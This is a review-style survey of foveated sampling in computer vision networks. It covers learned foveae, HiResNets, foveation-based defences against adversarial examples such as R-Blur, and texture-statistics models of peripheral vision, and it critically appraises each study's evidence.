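Sensitivity to position helps to locate objects. Jérémie and colleagues moved the point of gaze over an 11 by 11 grid and recorded the probability the network gave to the correct label at each point. The highest value fell inside the object's bounding box for 85.1% of images with the log-polar network and 78.7% with the ordinary retrained one. Looking at that best point raised classification accuracy to about 96% for both networks. This result shows how much a perfect choice of gaze could add, because the search used the correct label, which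 a classifier would not have.

### A fovea that emerges from training

Cheung, Weiss and Olshausen (2016), in *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes*, let training determine the sampling pattern, whereas designers of foveated sensors assume that a fovea is useful. Their network had four glimpses to find a handwritten digit among up to 20 fragments of other digits in a 100 by 100 pixel image. Each glimpse consisted of 144 samples, initially arranged in a uniform 12 by 12 grid, and each sample was an average of the image weighted by a small bell curve. Training could change the position and width of every bell curve, much as evolution might adjust a retina, but during a glimpse the network could only move the whole arrangement.

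During training, the samples moved into a dense centre of narrow bell curves and a sparse surround of wide ones. This difference between centre and surround became stronger when the digits varied in size. It largely disappeared when the network could also zoom by resizing the whole arrangement from one glimpse to the next. Cheung and colleagues conclude that a fovea substitutes for a zoom lens, which eyes lack, by providing a periphery for finding the target and a centre for identifying it.

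| Sampling | Error, one digit size (%) | Error, varied sizes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed uniform grid | 11.8 | 31.9 |
| Learned, movement only | 5.1 | 24.4 |
| Learned, movement and zoom | 4.0 | 24.1 |

Some of the drop in error from 11.8% to 5.1% may come from wider coverage rather than from the fovea, because the fixed grid covered only the central region of the image, while the learned samples spread out to cover all of it. A fixed uniform grid over the whole image would have separated the two effects. The emergence of the fovea is better evidence than the error rates, although it comes from an artificial task with one small target on a plain background.

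### Foveation inside the network

A sensor at the input fixes the point of gaze before any processing has taken place. HiResNets, described by Mall, Jain and Henriques (2026), in *HiResNets*, apply log-polar sampling repeatedly inside the network. They build on residual networks such as ResNet, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running set of feature maps, the residual stream. A HiResNet keeps this stream at high resolution, and its blocks work on small log-polar versions of it:

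u = warp_c(x), y = f(u), x ← x + unwarp_c(y)

Here x is the stream, c the focus point and f the convolutional layers. A small side network sets a new c for each group of blocks, so fine detail accumulates around several points. Whatever one group samples coarsely stays in the stream for the next group.

According to Mall and colleagues, the computation needed for the convolutions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the image's side length. Doubling the side from 1,024 to 2,048 pixels would then increase that computation by about 21%, whereas it would quadruple in an ordinary network. The rest of the network scales less well, because warping and copying the stream takes time and the stream still grows with the number of pixels. Measured running time rose almost in proportion to the side length. In one detection task, increasing the side from 640 to 1,400 pixels, which gives nearly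 five times as many pixels, made the network take 1.5 times as long.

The accuracy gains were largest where fine detail matters. On Ego4D, a set of videos filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, HiResNets scored 51 for small objects at a resolution of 1,200, compared with 43 for YOLOv11, a standard detector. For large objects, the scores were 29 and 28. The two systems differ in more than foveation, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. SqueezeTime, one of the networks that Mall and colleagues modified, allows a closer comparison. When predicting where the camera wearer looked in Ego4D at a resolution of 640, SqueezeTime had an F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) of 41, compared with 52 for the HiResNet.

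Mall and colleagues say that their networks foveate much as people do. The gaze scores are weak support for this because the task rewards matching recorded human gaze. An ablation is more informative about why the design works. Using one focus point for the whole network, instead of one per group of blocks, lowered accuracy by more than 7%, and fixing it at the centre of the image lowered accuracy further. The gains on these videos therefore depend on moving the focus and cannot be explained by subjects appearing at the centre of the frame.

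## Does a blurred or thinly sampled periphery reduce sensitivity to distortion?

The foveated sensors described so far discard peripheral detail to save computation. Losing that detail might also make a network harder to fool, because adversarial perturbations and many corruptions change an image's fine detail. Researchers first tested this idea by cropping the image, then by sampling the periphery thinly, and later by blurring it. Each method made networks more accurate under small attacks. The benefit nearly vanishes under larger attacks, and in the study with the most controls, much of the benefit comes from added noise.

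### Cropping to the object

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, used the crudest form of foveation. They cut out a region containing the object, resized it to fit the network's input and threw the rest away. Their argument builds on Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial perturbations, in which a network responds to small changes much as a weighted sum would. The score for the correct label on an attacked image then has two parts:

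f(x + ε) ≈ w·x + w·ε

Here x is the image, ε the perturbation and w the weights. The attack succeeds when the second part is negative enough to outweigh the first.

Luo and colleagues found that the linear description holds only locally. If a network were linear everywhere, a perturbation shown alone would produce a score equal to the change in score it causes when added to an image, but the two were unrelated. For small perturbations of a recognisable object, however, the score changed roughly in proportion to the size of the perturbation. A perturbation confined to the object's bounding box reduced accuracy almost as much as one covering the whole image, while confining it to the background left accuracy about 40 points higher.

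Cropping and resizing, written T, is also a linear operation, so the score after a crop is approximately w·T(x) + w·T(ε). Training photographs show objects at many sizes and positions, so networks learn to tolerate a shifted or enlarged object, and the first term hardly changes. The perturbation is fitted to particular pixels, and nothing in training preserves its effect when it moves. Suppose the object contributes 5 to the score and the perturbation −6, so the total is −1 and the network errs. If a crop leaves the 5 intact but weakens the −6 to −2, the total rises to 3 and the network's answer is correct again.

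The table shows top-5 accuracy in per cent. One method used a crop that followed the bounding box human annotators drew. The other averaged three crops around places where a separate model predicted people would look.

| Network | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, cropped to the box | Attacked, three predicted crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4 | 0.5 | 78.0 | 70.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4 | 1.0 | 83.1 | 78.8 |
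| VGG | 85.4 | 0.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |

Removing background clutter explains little of this recovery, since cropping clean images raised accuracy by only about 5 points. Averaging several crops also explains little of it, because a single shifted crop worked nearly as well as ten.

The recovery looks more complete than it is because Luo and colleagues used the smallest perturbation that caused an error on each image, so almost any weakening of it would undo the error. When the perturbation had a fixed size, averaging 5.3 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel, cropping to the box raised AlexNet's accuracy from 11.7% to 54.0%, still 24 points below its accuracy on clean images.

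A more serious problem is that the attack did not account for the crop. When Luo and colleagues computed the perturbation for the cropped image, accuracy fell to between 2% and 3%. They replied that a defender can then switch to a different crop, which restored accuracy to between 75% and 84%. But an attacker can prepare for many crops at once. *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points out that Athalye and colleagues later made adversarial images that survive scaling, shifting and other changes of viewpoint. Shah, Kashaf and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, call the reported gains "suspect" for this reason. They also object that a crop removes the periphery, whereas the eye only degrades it.

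### Retinal and cortical fixations

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020) kept a periphery and used an attack that accounted for it. They compared two foveated models with two baselines, all built on small ResNets.

The "retinal fixations" model resamples the image less densely farther from the fixation point, mimicking the density of cones, and an ordinary network classifies the warped image. The "cortical fixations" model imitates the range of receptive field sizes in V1. It takes four square crops around the fixation point, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, and resizes them all to 40 by 40 pixels, so the smallest keeps full detail and the largest gives a coarse view of the surroundings. Each crop goes to its own branch of the network, and a final layer combines the branches.

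Both models average their outputs over five fixations, one at the centre and four towards the corners. Averaging over views can raise accuracy by itself, so Vuyyuru and colleagues added a "coarse fixations" baseline, which applies a standard network to five overlapping regions of the image at full detail. In the study's preprint, each region measures 224 by 224 pixels, about half the area of the 320 by 320 pixel image. The table gives top-1 accuracy on clean images in per cent.

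| Images | Standard | Coarse fixations | Retinal fixations | Cortical fixations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.13 | 87.70 | 88.88 | 85.16 |
| ImageNet, 10 categories | 89.4 | 91.2 | 90.2 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet, 100 categories | 76.80 | 78.42 | 78.22 | 73.62 |
| ImageNet, all categories | 59.46 | 61.28 | 62.90 | 56.32 |

On the full ImageNet, the retinal model gained 3.4 points over the standard network, and the coarse baseline suggests that about half of this gain came from combining five views. The cortical model lost accuracy on all four datasets.

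Under attack, both foveated models beat the better baseline by 0 to 30 points when the L∞ limit was 0.02 or less (about 5/255), with pixel values from 0 to 1. The advantage disappeared at larger limits. On CIFAR-10, both foveated models did worse under attack than an adversarially trained network.

Faulty attacks probably do not explain the gain. Gradients passed through the resampling step, and the models did worse under PGD than under a one-step attack, as expected. Attacks that used a substitute network were much weaker than PGD. Running PGD for up to 1,000 steps barely reduced accuracy further.

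The ablations are less conclusive. Vuyyuru and colleagues attribute the retinal model's robustness to its uneven sampling because it was more robust than both the coarse baseline and a version that cropped and enlarged the same regions. Neither control, as they describe it, lowers the resolution of the network's input, so a comparison with an equally coarse image is missing. Their cortical ablations suggest that coarseness matters. The branch with the largest crop, which receives a shrunken image, was more robust on its own than the baselines, though less robust than all four branches together. Blurring the regions helped slightly, and splitting a network into branches without changing the scale did not help.

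Two groups have re-tested the retinal model. In *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022) attacked it on CIFAR-10 with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They confirmed that the model helps under small attacks but falls behind adversarial training at 4/255 and 8/255. They also tested common corruptions, which the original study had not. The averages below, in per cent, come from their results for individual corruptions. The adversarially trained network was trained on perturbations of up to 4/255.

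| Corruptions | Standard | Retinal fixations | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 47.5 | 52.9 | 78.3 |
| Blur | 64.9 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| Weather and brightness | 79.0 | 80.5 | 74.2 |
| Digital effects | 71.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| All 15 | 66.9 | 75.5 | 75.4 |

The retinal model improved most on blur and on pixelation, where accuracy rose from 67.0% to 86.0%. It is trained on images whose periphery has already lost detail, so these corruptions resemble its usual input. It gained much less on noise, and its accuracy on fog fell from 81.4% to 80.6%.

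These gains did not carry over to larger images. When Shah and colleagues trained the retinal model on ImageNet, its accuracy on corrupted images was 32.5%, compared with 33.6% for a plain ResNet. Their attack results imply an accuracy of about 8% at an L∞ limit of 0.002 and close to zero at 0.004. The two studies used different networks, attacks and fixation points, but the number of categories probably matters too. Most of Vuyyuru and colleagues' experiments used ten categories chosen to look distinct, so a small shift in the scores was less likely to change the answer.

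### How R-Blur degrades the periphery

Shah and colleagues' own method, R-Blur, adds noise to the image, blurs it increasingly with distance from the fixation point and removes colour from the periphery. It keeps the pixel grid unchanged, so an ordinary network receives an image of the usual size.

The first step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.125, or about 32 of the 255 brightness steps, to imitate the variable firing of cells in the retina. R-Blur next calculates the eccentricity of every pixel:

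e = max(|x − x_f|, |y − y_f|) / W

The fixation point is (x_f, y_f), and W is the width of the visual field in pixels. This measure makes lines of equal eccentricity square instead of circular, which speeds up the blurring.

Colour acuity, D_C, and grey acuity, D_R, are both functions of e. D_C is highest at the fixation point and falls steeply away from it, while D_R rises with eccentricity but never exceeds 0.12. Shah and colleagues chose the curves to approximate human acuity in daylight, which relies on cones, and in dim light, which relies on rods. Combining the two in one image is a simplification, because people also use cones in their peripheral vision when the light is good.

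R-Blur then makes a colour copy and a grey copy of the noisy image and blurs each with a bell curve whose width depends on the acuity D at that pixel:

σ = 0.05 · W · (1 − D)

For an image 224 pixels wide, R-Blur applies no blur where acuity is 1, a blur with a standard deviation of 5.6 pixels where acuity is 0.5, and one of about 11 pixels where acuity is near zero. Grey acuity is always low, so the grey copy has a blur of at least 10 pixels everywhere. R-Blur groups similar acuity values to save time, so each copy contains a few zones of constant blur.

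The last step mixes the two copies pixel by pixel:

v = (v_c · D_C + v_g · D_R) / (D_C + D_R)

Near the fixation point, colour acuity dominates, and the result is sharp and colourful. Farther out, if colour acuity has dropped to 0.03 and grey acuity is 0.11, the mixture is 21% colour copy and 79% grey copy.

During training, R-Blur varies the fixation point and the size of the sharp region at random. In testing, the sharp region is 48 pixels wide, just under 5% of the image's area. A separate network, DeepGaze-III, predicts five places a person would be likely to look, and the classifier averages its outputs over them. R-Blur therefore saves no computation. With five predicted fixations, it processed 29 images a second, compared with 370 for the plain network.

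### Results on ImageNet

Shah and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet for each condition. The attack column covers APGD attacks of several sizes under the L∞ and L2 norms, and all figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean | Corruptions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 70.3 | 33.6 | 0.1 |
| Five shifted and rotated views | 68.3 | 30.8 | 2.0 |
| Retinal fixations | 67.7 | 32.5 | 2.2 |
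| VOneBlock | 68.7 | 35.8 | 11.9 |
| R-Blur | 60.5 | 39.0 | 17.2 |
| Adversarial training | 61.3 | 34.2 | 43.5 |

R-Blur was the most accurate network on corrupted images and beat the other biologically inspired designs under attack. It lost nearly 10 points on clean images, about as much as adversarial training, which was far more robust to attack. R-Blur scored 3.2 points higher than the VOneBlock on corrupted images and 5.3 higher under attack but 8.2 lower on clean images, so their averages across the three conditions are almost identical (38.9% and 38.8%). On Ecoset, a collection of photographs in 565 everyday categories, R-Blur was again the most accurate on corrupted images and trailed only adversarial training under attack.

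R-Blur's advantage over the plain ResNet on corrupted images grows with the severity of the corruption. At the mildest of the five levels, R-Blur had an accuracy of 52% and the ResNet 53%. At the most severe, R-Blur had 23% and the ResNet 13%. The test left out Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur because R-Blur applies both, but 7 of the 17 remaining corruptions are other kinds of noise and blur. Shah and colleagues argue that training on one kind of noise does not usually help with another, as Geirhos and colleagues had found. Training on noisy, blurred images still gives a network an advantage on this test, and the overall average does not show how large that advantage is.

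On ImageNet, R-Blur's accuracy under attack fell quickly as the perturbations grew, from 35% at an L∞ limit of 0.002 to 18% at 0.004 and 2% at 0.008 (about 2/255). With only ten Ecoset categories, it was 81%, 70% and 44% at the same limits. The main result in the paper's ablation, a rise from near zero to about 45%, is for those ten categories, so it is weak evidence of robustness on ImageNet.

Adversarial training also looks better than R-Blur when results are grouped by distortion strength. In an earlier version of *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) averaged results across both attacks and corruptions. On ImageNet, adversarial training scored 48.0% and R-Blur 41.0% for weak distortions, compared with 30.6% and 18.2% for strong ones.

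Shah and colleagues checked that the attacks worked properly. They drew the noise once and reused it, so randomness could not mislead the attack. Increasing the number of steps from 25 to 50 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, and AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, lowered it by at most 3 points. However, DeepGaze-III chose the fixations on the clean image, so the attack could not move them. This restriction probably matters little, because five fixed points worked as well as predicted fixations.

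### What the certification test adds

A certificate rules out every label-changing perturbation up to a given size, which a failed attack cannot do. Shah and colleagues used randomised smoothing, classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each image and taking the most common label. If that label's lead is large enough, a statistical test gives an L2 radius within which no perturbation can change it, with at least 99.9% confidence. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

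An ordinary network trained on noise of the same strength as R-Blur's, 0.125, did slightly better than R-Blur when the test noise also had that strength. When the test noise was twice as strong, R-Blur did better, by more than 10 points at a radius of about 1 on ImageNet. An R-Blur network trained without noise still reached more than half the certified accuracy of the version trained with it, so blur and loss of colour also contribute independently of the noise.

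The certificates apply to the vote over noisy copies, which is a different classifier from the one in the attack experiments. They were also computed on a small sample of 200 images per dataset. The comparison at doubled noise omits the obvious baseline, an ordinary network trained on the stronger noise. This comparison supports the claim that R-Blur is more robust to noise it was not trained on, but it does not show that foveation gives the largest certificates.

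### How much comes from foveation itself?

Shah and colleagues' ablations used the ten Ecoset categories and an L∞ limit of 0.008. The upper part of the table shows results with one component of R-Blur removed at a time. The lower part shows results with R-Blur replaced by simpler treatments applied uniformly across the image. Figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
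| Full R-Blur | 89 | 44 |
| Five fixed points instead of predicted ones | 88 | 45 |
| Without loss of colour | 89 | 43 |
| One central fixation | 88 | 34 |
| Without blur | 87 | 17 |
| Without noise | 90 | 11 |
| Uniform blur and noise | 85 | 36 |
| Noise only | 91 | 30 |
| Uniform blur only | 88 | 5 |
| Uniform loss of colour only | 92 | 0 |

Noise contributed most, as in VOneNets, followed by blur. Uniform blur alone achieved only 5%, while R-Blur without noise achieved 11%. Strengthening the uniform blur did not close the gap, because beyond a certain point it reduced both clean accuracy and robustness.

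The result for uniform blur and noise together weakens the case for foveation. That network reached 36% accuracy under attack, within 8 points of the full method and slightly above R-Blur with one central fixation. R-Blur therefore has an advantage under attack only when the network combines several fixations, each of which leaves a different part of the image sharp. Combining views is not enough by itself, since the network that averaged five shifted and rotated views had almost no robustness on ImageNet. Foveation does clearly preserve clean accuracy, which was 88% with one fixation, compared with 85% for uniform blur and noise.

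The components' contributions are also not additive. Noise alone gave 30%, yet R-Blur without blur, which keeps the noise, gave only 17%. The size of each component's effect depends on which others are present, so the ranking is more reliable than the individual differences.

Shah and colleagues compared R-Blur with noise alone and uniform blur alone on the full ImageNet. The table shows accuracy in per cent at three L∞ limits.

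| Training images | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform blur | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise | 34 | 10 | 0 |
| R-Blur | 35 | 18 | 2 |

Noise accounts for nearly all of the robustness at the smallest limit. At the middle limit, R-Blur adds 8 points. It is unclear how much of this gain depends on the periphery being blurrier than the centre, because the comparison lacks a network trained on both noise and uniform blur.

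Shah and colleagues varied the factor of 0.05 in their blur formula and found that values above 0.01 made no significant difference to accuracy or robustness. On a 224-pixel image, a factor of 0.01 limits the blur to about 2 pixels, compared with the 11 they used. Mild peripheral blur therefore did as well as severe blur, so closely matching human acuity seems to matter little.

Better fixations could recover some of the lost accuracy. When Shah and colleagues tried 49 fixation points and counted an image as correct if any of them gave the right label, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 10 points, roughly to the level of the plain network. That comparison favours the fixating model, because the plain network had only one attempt and a real system would have to choose among the 49 answers without access to the right label. The choice of fixation can also decide whether an attack succeeds.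 In one example from *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024), a model whose starting point can be chosen mislabelled an attacked photograph of a goldfish from several points and labelled it correctly only from one near the head.

Later work extends the idea but does not settle what foveation contributes. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that a foveated transformer beat DeiT, a standard vision transformer, under all 12 attacks tested, with an average improvement of 27%. DeiT has no defence against such attacks, so this comparison resembles the one between R-Blur and the plain ResNet. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training on images degraded across their whole area, with no fovea, improved robustness to both corruptions and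 attacks.

### Peripheral blur as an aid to recognition

R-Blur loses accuracy on clean images, but some evidence suggests that a blurred periphery can help on such images too. Pramod, Katti and Arun (2018), in *Human peripheral blur is optimal for object recognition*, argue that fine detail in the background causes false alarms because parts of it resemble the target. In their opening example, a standard object detector found the person in a street scene but also mistook a traffic cone for a person. When they blurred the scene more heavily farther from the person, the detector no longer made that mistake.

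To test the idea, they trained six copies of VGG-16 on about 500,000 ImageNet photographs. One copy received sharp images. The other five received images that grew blurrier with distance from the labelled object, at rates from a quarter to four times that of human vision. Each network's test images had the same blur as its training images. The table shows top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Rate of blurring, relative to human vision | Training images | Test images |
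|---|---|---|
| No blur | 65.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.25 | 61.0 | 49.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.8 | 50.7 |
| 1 | 73.0 | 52.1 |
| 2 | 63.4 | 49.7 |
| 4 | 58.9 | 48.0 |

The network with human-like blur did best. From early in training, it recognised more objects of each category and gave fewer false alarms than the network trained on sharp images. Pramod and colleagues rejected the idea that the blur merely made the object stand out. If it had, stronger blur should have helped even more, but accuracy fell.

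That argument does not rule out a mixture of the two effects. Blur centred on the object reveals the object's location, a cue that the network with sharp images lacks, but too much blur removes useful context. Together, these effects would produce an optimum at some intermediate level of blur. Separating them would have required centring the blur on points chosen without knowledge of the label.

The evidence that the optimum coincides with human vision is also thin. Pramod and colleagues trained only one network at each level of blur, and accuracy varied irregularly between levels. The mildest blur gave lower test accuracy than no blur, although the images were nearly the same, so differences of about a point may be chance. The network with human-like blur also scored 7 to 14 points above all the others on its training images, which suggests that its training went unusually well. Their significance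 test compared accuracy across the 1,000 categories and does not account for variation between training runs. A second architecture, trained to recognise people in another image collection, also did best with human-like blur, which provides some support. The conversion from pixels to degrees assumes a viewing distance of 120 centimetres, and Pramod and colleagues report that the size of the benefit changed with this choice.

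Pramod and colleagues avoided the problem of training runs in a separate analysis. They applied Gabor filters to patches at different distances from the image centre and trained simple classifiers to identify 11 categories from the filter responses. Fine stripes were most informative near the centre and coarse stripes farther out. Because photographers tend to centre their subjects, this result is at least as much about photographs as about natural vision.

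People showed no benefit from added blur. When they judged whether a briefly shown scene contained an animal, accuracy was 94.9% for sharp images, 94.5% with human-like blur and 93.0% with blur that increased four times as fast. Their reactions slowed only for the steepest blur, from 529 to 545 milliseconds. Pramod and colleagues had predicted this pattern, because the eye already blurs the periphery and a similar blur in the image removes little more. The result fits their theory, but also the ordinary view that people manage without peripheral detail.

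## What changes when the periphery is coded as texture?

Coding the periphery as texture keeps fine detail, such as the strokes of letters or the leaves of a hedge, but loses the exact position of each piece, whereas blurring removes the detail and keeps the layout. Vision scientists have built models that convert photographs into images with this kind of loss, and researchers have trained and tested networks on these images. Networks recognised scenes better with a textured periphery than with a blurred one, but no better than with an intact one. The evidence that texture coding protects networks against attack is limited.

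### Why many vision scientists prefer texture to blur

*SideEye* (Fridman, Reimer and colleagues, 2017) describes peripheral information loss as far more complex than a blur that grows with distance from gaze, mainly because low resolution cannot explain crowding. *COCO-Periph* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2024) adds that most of the loss occurs in the visual cortex, after the signal has left the retina.

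Balas, Nakano and Rosenholtz (2009) explained crowding with summary statistics. If the visual system pools its signals over a region that covers a letter A and the letters beside it, the statistics record what kinds of stroke the region contains and how often strokes meet, but not which stroke belongs to which letter. That would account for both the mixed-up letter parts and the critical spacing.

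Researchers test such a model by synthesising a new image with the same statistics as the original and letting people look straight at it. If the statistics capture the information that peripheral vision keeps, a task should be about as hard when people look directly at the new image as when they see the original peripherally. Harrington and colleagues report that the Texture Tiling Model, which Rosenholtz's group developed, has predicted human performance this way for peripheral object recognition, visual search and several judgements about scenes.

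Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli set a stricter test in 2011, asking whether people could see any difference between images with the same statistics. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, explain the measure they used:

scale = diameter of the pooling region / eccentricity

At a scale of 0.5, a region 10 degrees from the point of gaze is 5 degrees wide. Larger scales discard more information, but people could not tell two synthesised images apart at scales up to about 0.5. Receptive fields in V2, the visual area after V1, grow with eccentricity at about this rate, and the critical spacing in crowding is also about half the eccentricity. Several researchers concluded that V2, crowding and the everyday appearance of the periphery are linked.

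### How to build an image from statistics

Most of these models use statistics that Javier Portilla and Simoncelli published in 2000. The first step is to split the image with a steerable pyramid, a bank of striped filters much like the Gabor filters in the VOneBlock. The models in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) use filters of six sizes and four orientations. As in a complex cell, paired filters give a magnitude that does not depend on the exact position of the stripes.

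The second step summarises the filter responses. *GramStatTexNet* (DuTell, Yun and colleagues, 2026) lists autocorrelations and statistics of pixel values and filter-response magnitudes among the Portilla–Simoncelli statistics. An autocorrelation measures how closely a pattern resembles a shifted copy of itself, so it captures regular spacing. Other correlations compare the responses of filters that differ in orientation or size.

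To see what such correlations keep and lose, suppose a region has four positions, and a vertical and a horizontal filter each output 1 where there is a stroke in their orientation and 0 elsewhere.

| Content of the region | Vertical filter | Horizontal filter | Mean of each filter | Mean of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses at positions 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crosses at positions 2 and 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
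| Separate strokes | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The mean of the product distinguishes crosses from separate strokes, which the two averages alone cannot do. But the numbers in the last two columns stay the same when the crosses move.

The third step creates the new image. The program usually starts from random noise, computes the same statistics in every pooling region and compares them with those of the original photograph:

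mismatch = Σ_r Σ_k [S_k,r(new image) − S_k,r(photograph)]²

Here S_k,r is statistic k in region r. The program calculates how each pixel affects the mismatch, adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeats until the mismatch is close to zero. Starting from a different noise image gives a different result with the same statistics. The regions overlap, so each pixel must fit the statistics of several regions, which preserves the scene's overall layout even though details move within each region.

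### Can people see the difference?

Freeman and Simoncelli's participants compared synthesised images only with each other, never with the original photographs. Wallis and colleagues objected that this comparison can make a model seem more accurate than it is. For example, two patches of random noise with the brightness and contrast of a photograph are hard to tell apart, but neither looks like the photograph.

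They therefore repeated the experiment with the originals included. Ten of their 20 photographs were "scene-like", with faces, text, buildings or long edges, and ten were "texture-like", with large areas of grass, gravel or fur. On each trial, people saw three images one after another, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. The table gives the critical scale, which is the largest scale at which people could not see the difference.

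| Comparison | Scene-like photographs | Texture-like photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Two synthesised images | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Original and synthesised image | 0.22 | 0.36 |

At a scale of 0.5, everyone could easily tell the originals from the synthesised images. For scene-like photographs, people still noticed the difference at 0.25, the smallest scale the program could produce, so 0.22 is an extrapolation and the true value may be lower. These scales are closer to the receptive fields of V1 than to those of V2. Synthesis matched the statistics less closely for scene-like photographs, but excluding the worst matches hardly changed the results (0.24 against 0.36).

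The difference between the two kinds of photograph is a problem for the theory. If the visual system pooled the model's statistics over the same regions in every image, a single scale would have to make the changes undetectable in every photograph, and the photograph that needed the smallest scale would set the limit. Wallis and colleagues had sorted the photographs partly by how hard they were in a pilot experiment, which could have exaggerated the difference. In a second experiment, they selected images without a pilot and distorted one small patch 6 degrees from gaze. Sensitivity to the distortion again depended on whether the patch was scene-like or texture-like. They suggest that the visual system also divides a scene into objects and surfaces, which local pooling does not do.

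Broderick and colleagues defend pooling but interpret the critical scale differently. They tested two simpler models, one that averages brightness and one that averages both brightness and the squared filter responses. The critical scale for the brightness-only model was about a quarter of that for the other. A small critical scale may therefore mean that the model pools the wrong features rather than that the visual system pools over small regions. If a model's features differ from those that people use, its metamers will not match theirs at any scale. This explanation is consistent with the results for scene-like photographs, but it does not identify the missing features. Wallis and colleagues also tried features from a deep network, and people could still tell scene-like originals from the synthesised versions.

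Broderick and colleagues also confirmed that people detect differences at smaller scales when they compare a synthesised image with the original than when they compare two synthesised images. Starting the synthesis from another photograph instead of noise lowered the critical scale for pairs of synthesised images but not for comparisons with the original. The 0.5 figure therefore depends on how Freeman and Simoncelli made and compared their images, so it should not be used as a general estimate of how much distortion people overlook. The Texture Tiling Model's success at predicting task performance is less affected by this dispute, because an image can preserve the information people need for a task and still look different from the original.

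### Faster ways to make the images

Training a network takes many thousands of images, and one image from the Texture Tiling Model can take more than five hours. At that rate, a single machine would need over 50 years to process the 90,000 training images that Deza and Konkle (2020), in *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*, used. They compared the speed of four methods:

| Method | How it represents texture | Time per image |
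|---|---|---|
| Freeman and Simoncelli | Portilla–Simoncelli statistics | Hours |
| Wallis and colleagues | Features from several layers of a deep network | Minutes |
| Deza, Jonnalagadda and Eckstein (2019) | Features from one layer of a deep network | About a second |
| Fridman and colleagues | A network trained to imitate the Texture Tiling Model | Milliseconds |

Deza and Konkle chose the third method, although Fridman and colleagues' method was far faster. Nobody had tested the faster method on people in the same way, and it did not produce an undistorted image through the same processing steps to serve as a baseline.

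GramStatTexNet, a model by DuTell and colleagues, computes the correlation between every pair of filter responses. This gives 28,929 statistics per region, compared with 8,400 for the Portilla–Simoncelli method in their experiments. On each of nine measures of image quality, its textures were better than the Portilla–Simoncelli textures in at least 30 of 47 categories. They roughly matched those of a deep-network method that uses 30 times as many statistics. When DuTell and colleagues kept only the 1,758 correlations most like the Portilla–Simoncelli statistics, the images preserved little more than the coarse character of each texture. The Portilla–Simoncelli set may therefore omit correlations that affect how textures look, but it is unknown whether people's peripheral vision uses them.

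Many of the 28,929 statistics are redundant. DuTell and colleagues ranked them by how well they distinguish one texture from another and got acceptable images from the top 5,000. Randomly chosen sets of the same size worked even better, so distinguishing textures evidently requires different information from reproducing them. In some cases, 1,000 random statistics were enough.

The reduction matters most for whole scenes, because each pooling region needs its own statistics. For a photograph with 1.2 million pixel values, the full model with 115 regions uses 3.3 million numbers, while a model with 5,000 statistics per region uses 575,000. The resulting images are clear in the centre and increasingly distorted around it, but DuTell and colleagues did not test them on people. Synthesis may not speed up in proportion to the reduction, because the program must still adjust the pixels step by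 step.

### Training networks to recognise scenes with a textured periphery

Deza and Konkle asked how a textured periphery affects what a network learns. Their front-end uses style transfer, a technique that gives one picture the texture of another. An encoder, part of the network VGG19, turns the image into maps of features. Within each pooling region, the front-end adjusts the features of a noise image so that they have the same mean and standard deviation as those of the photograph, then mixes the two:

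texture = σ · (n − μ_n)/σ_n + μ

mixture = (1 − α) · c + α · texture

Here c is a feature of the photograph, with mean μ and standard deviation σ in that region, and n is the same feature of the noise, with mean μ_n and standard deviation σ_n. The weight α sets the strength of the distortion. A decoder turns the mixture back into an image.

Suppose a feature has the values 2, 2, 6 and 6 at four places in a region, so its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2. Noise values of 1, −1, 1 and −1 become 6, 2, 6 and 2, which have the same mean and standard deviation in a different arrangement. With α at 0.5, the mixture of the two sets is 4, 2, 6 and 4. This method matches far simpler statistics than Portilla and Simoncelli's method does, but each deep feature already describes a combination of edges.

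Deza and Konkle used a distortion strong enough for people to notice, with a scale of 0.4. In earlier tests of the same transform, people could tell the result from the original above a scale of about 0.24. At 10 degrees from gaze, the regions are therefore 4 degrees wide instead of 2.4. Deza and Konkle exaggerated the distortion to make its effects on the network easier to detect, but the results may not apply to a periphery that matches human vision.

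Deza and Konkle compared the textured images with three other sets. The reference images passed through the same encoder and decoder with no texture added. The second set had the same blur everywhere, and the third had foveated blur, with a sharp centre and an increasingly blurred surround. They chose the amount of blur to match the textured images on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas. For the foveated blur, they matched each ring around the centre separately.

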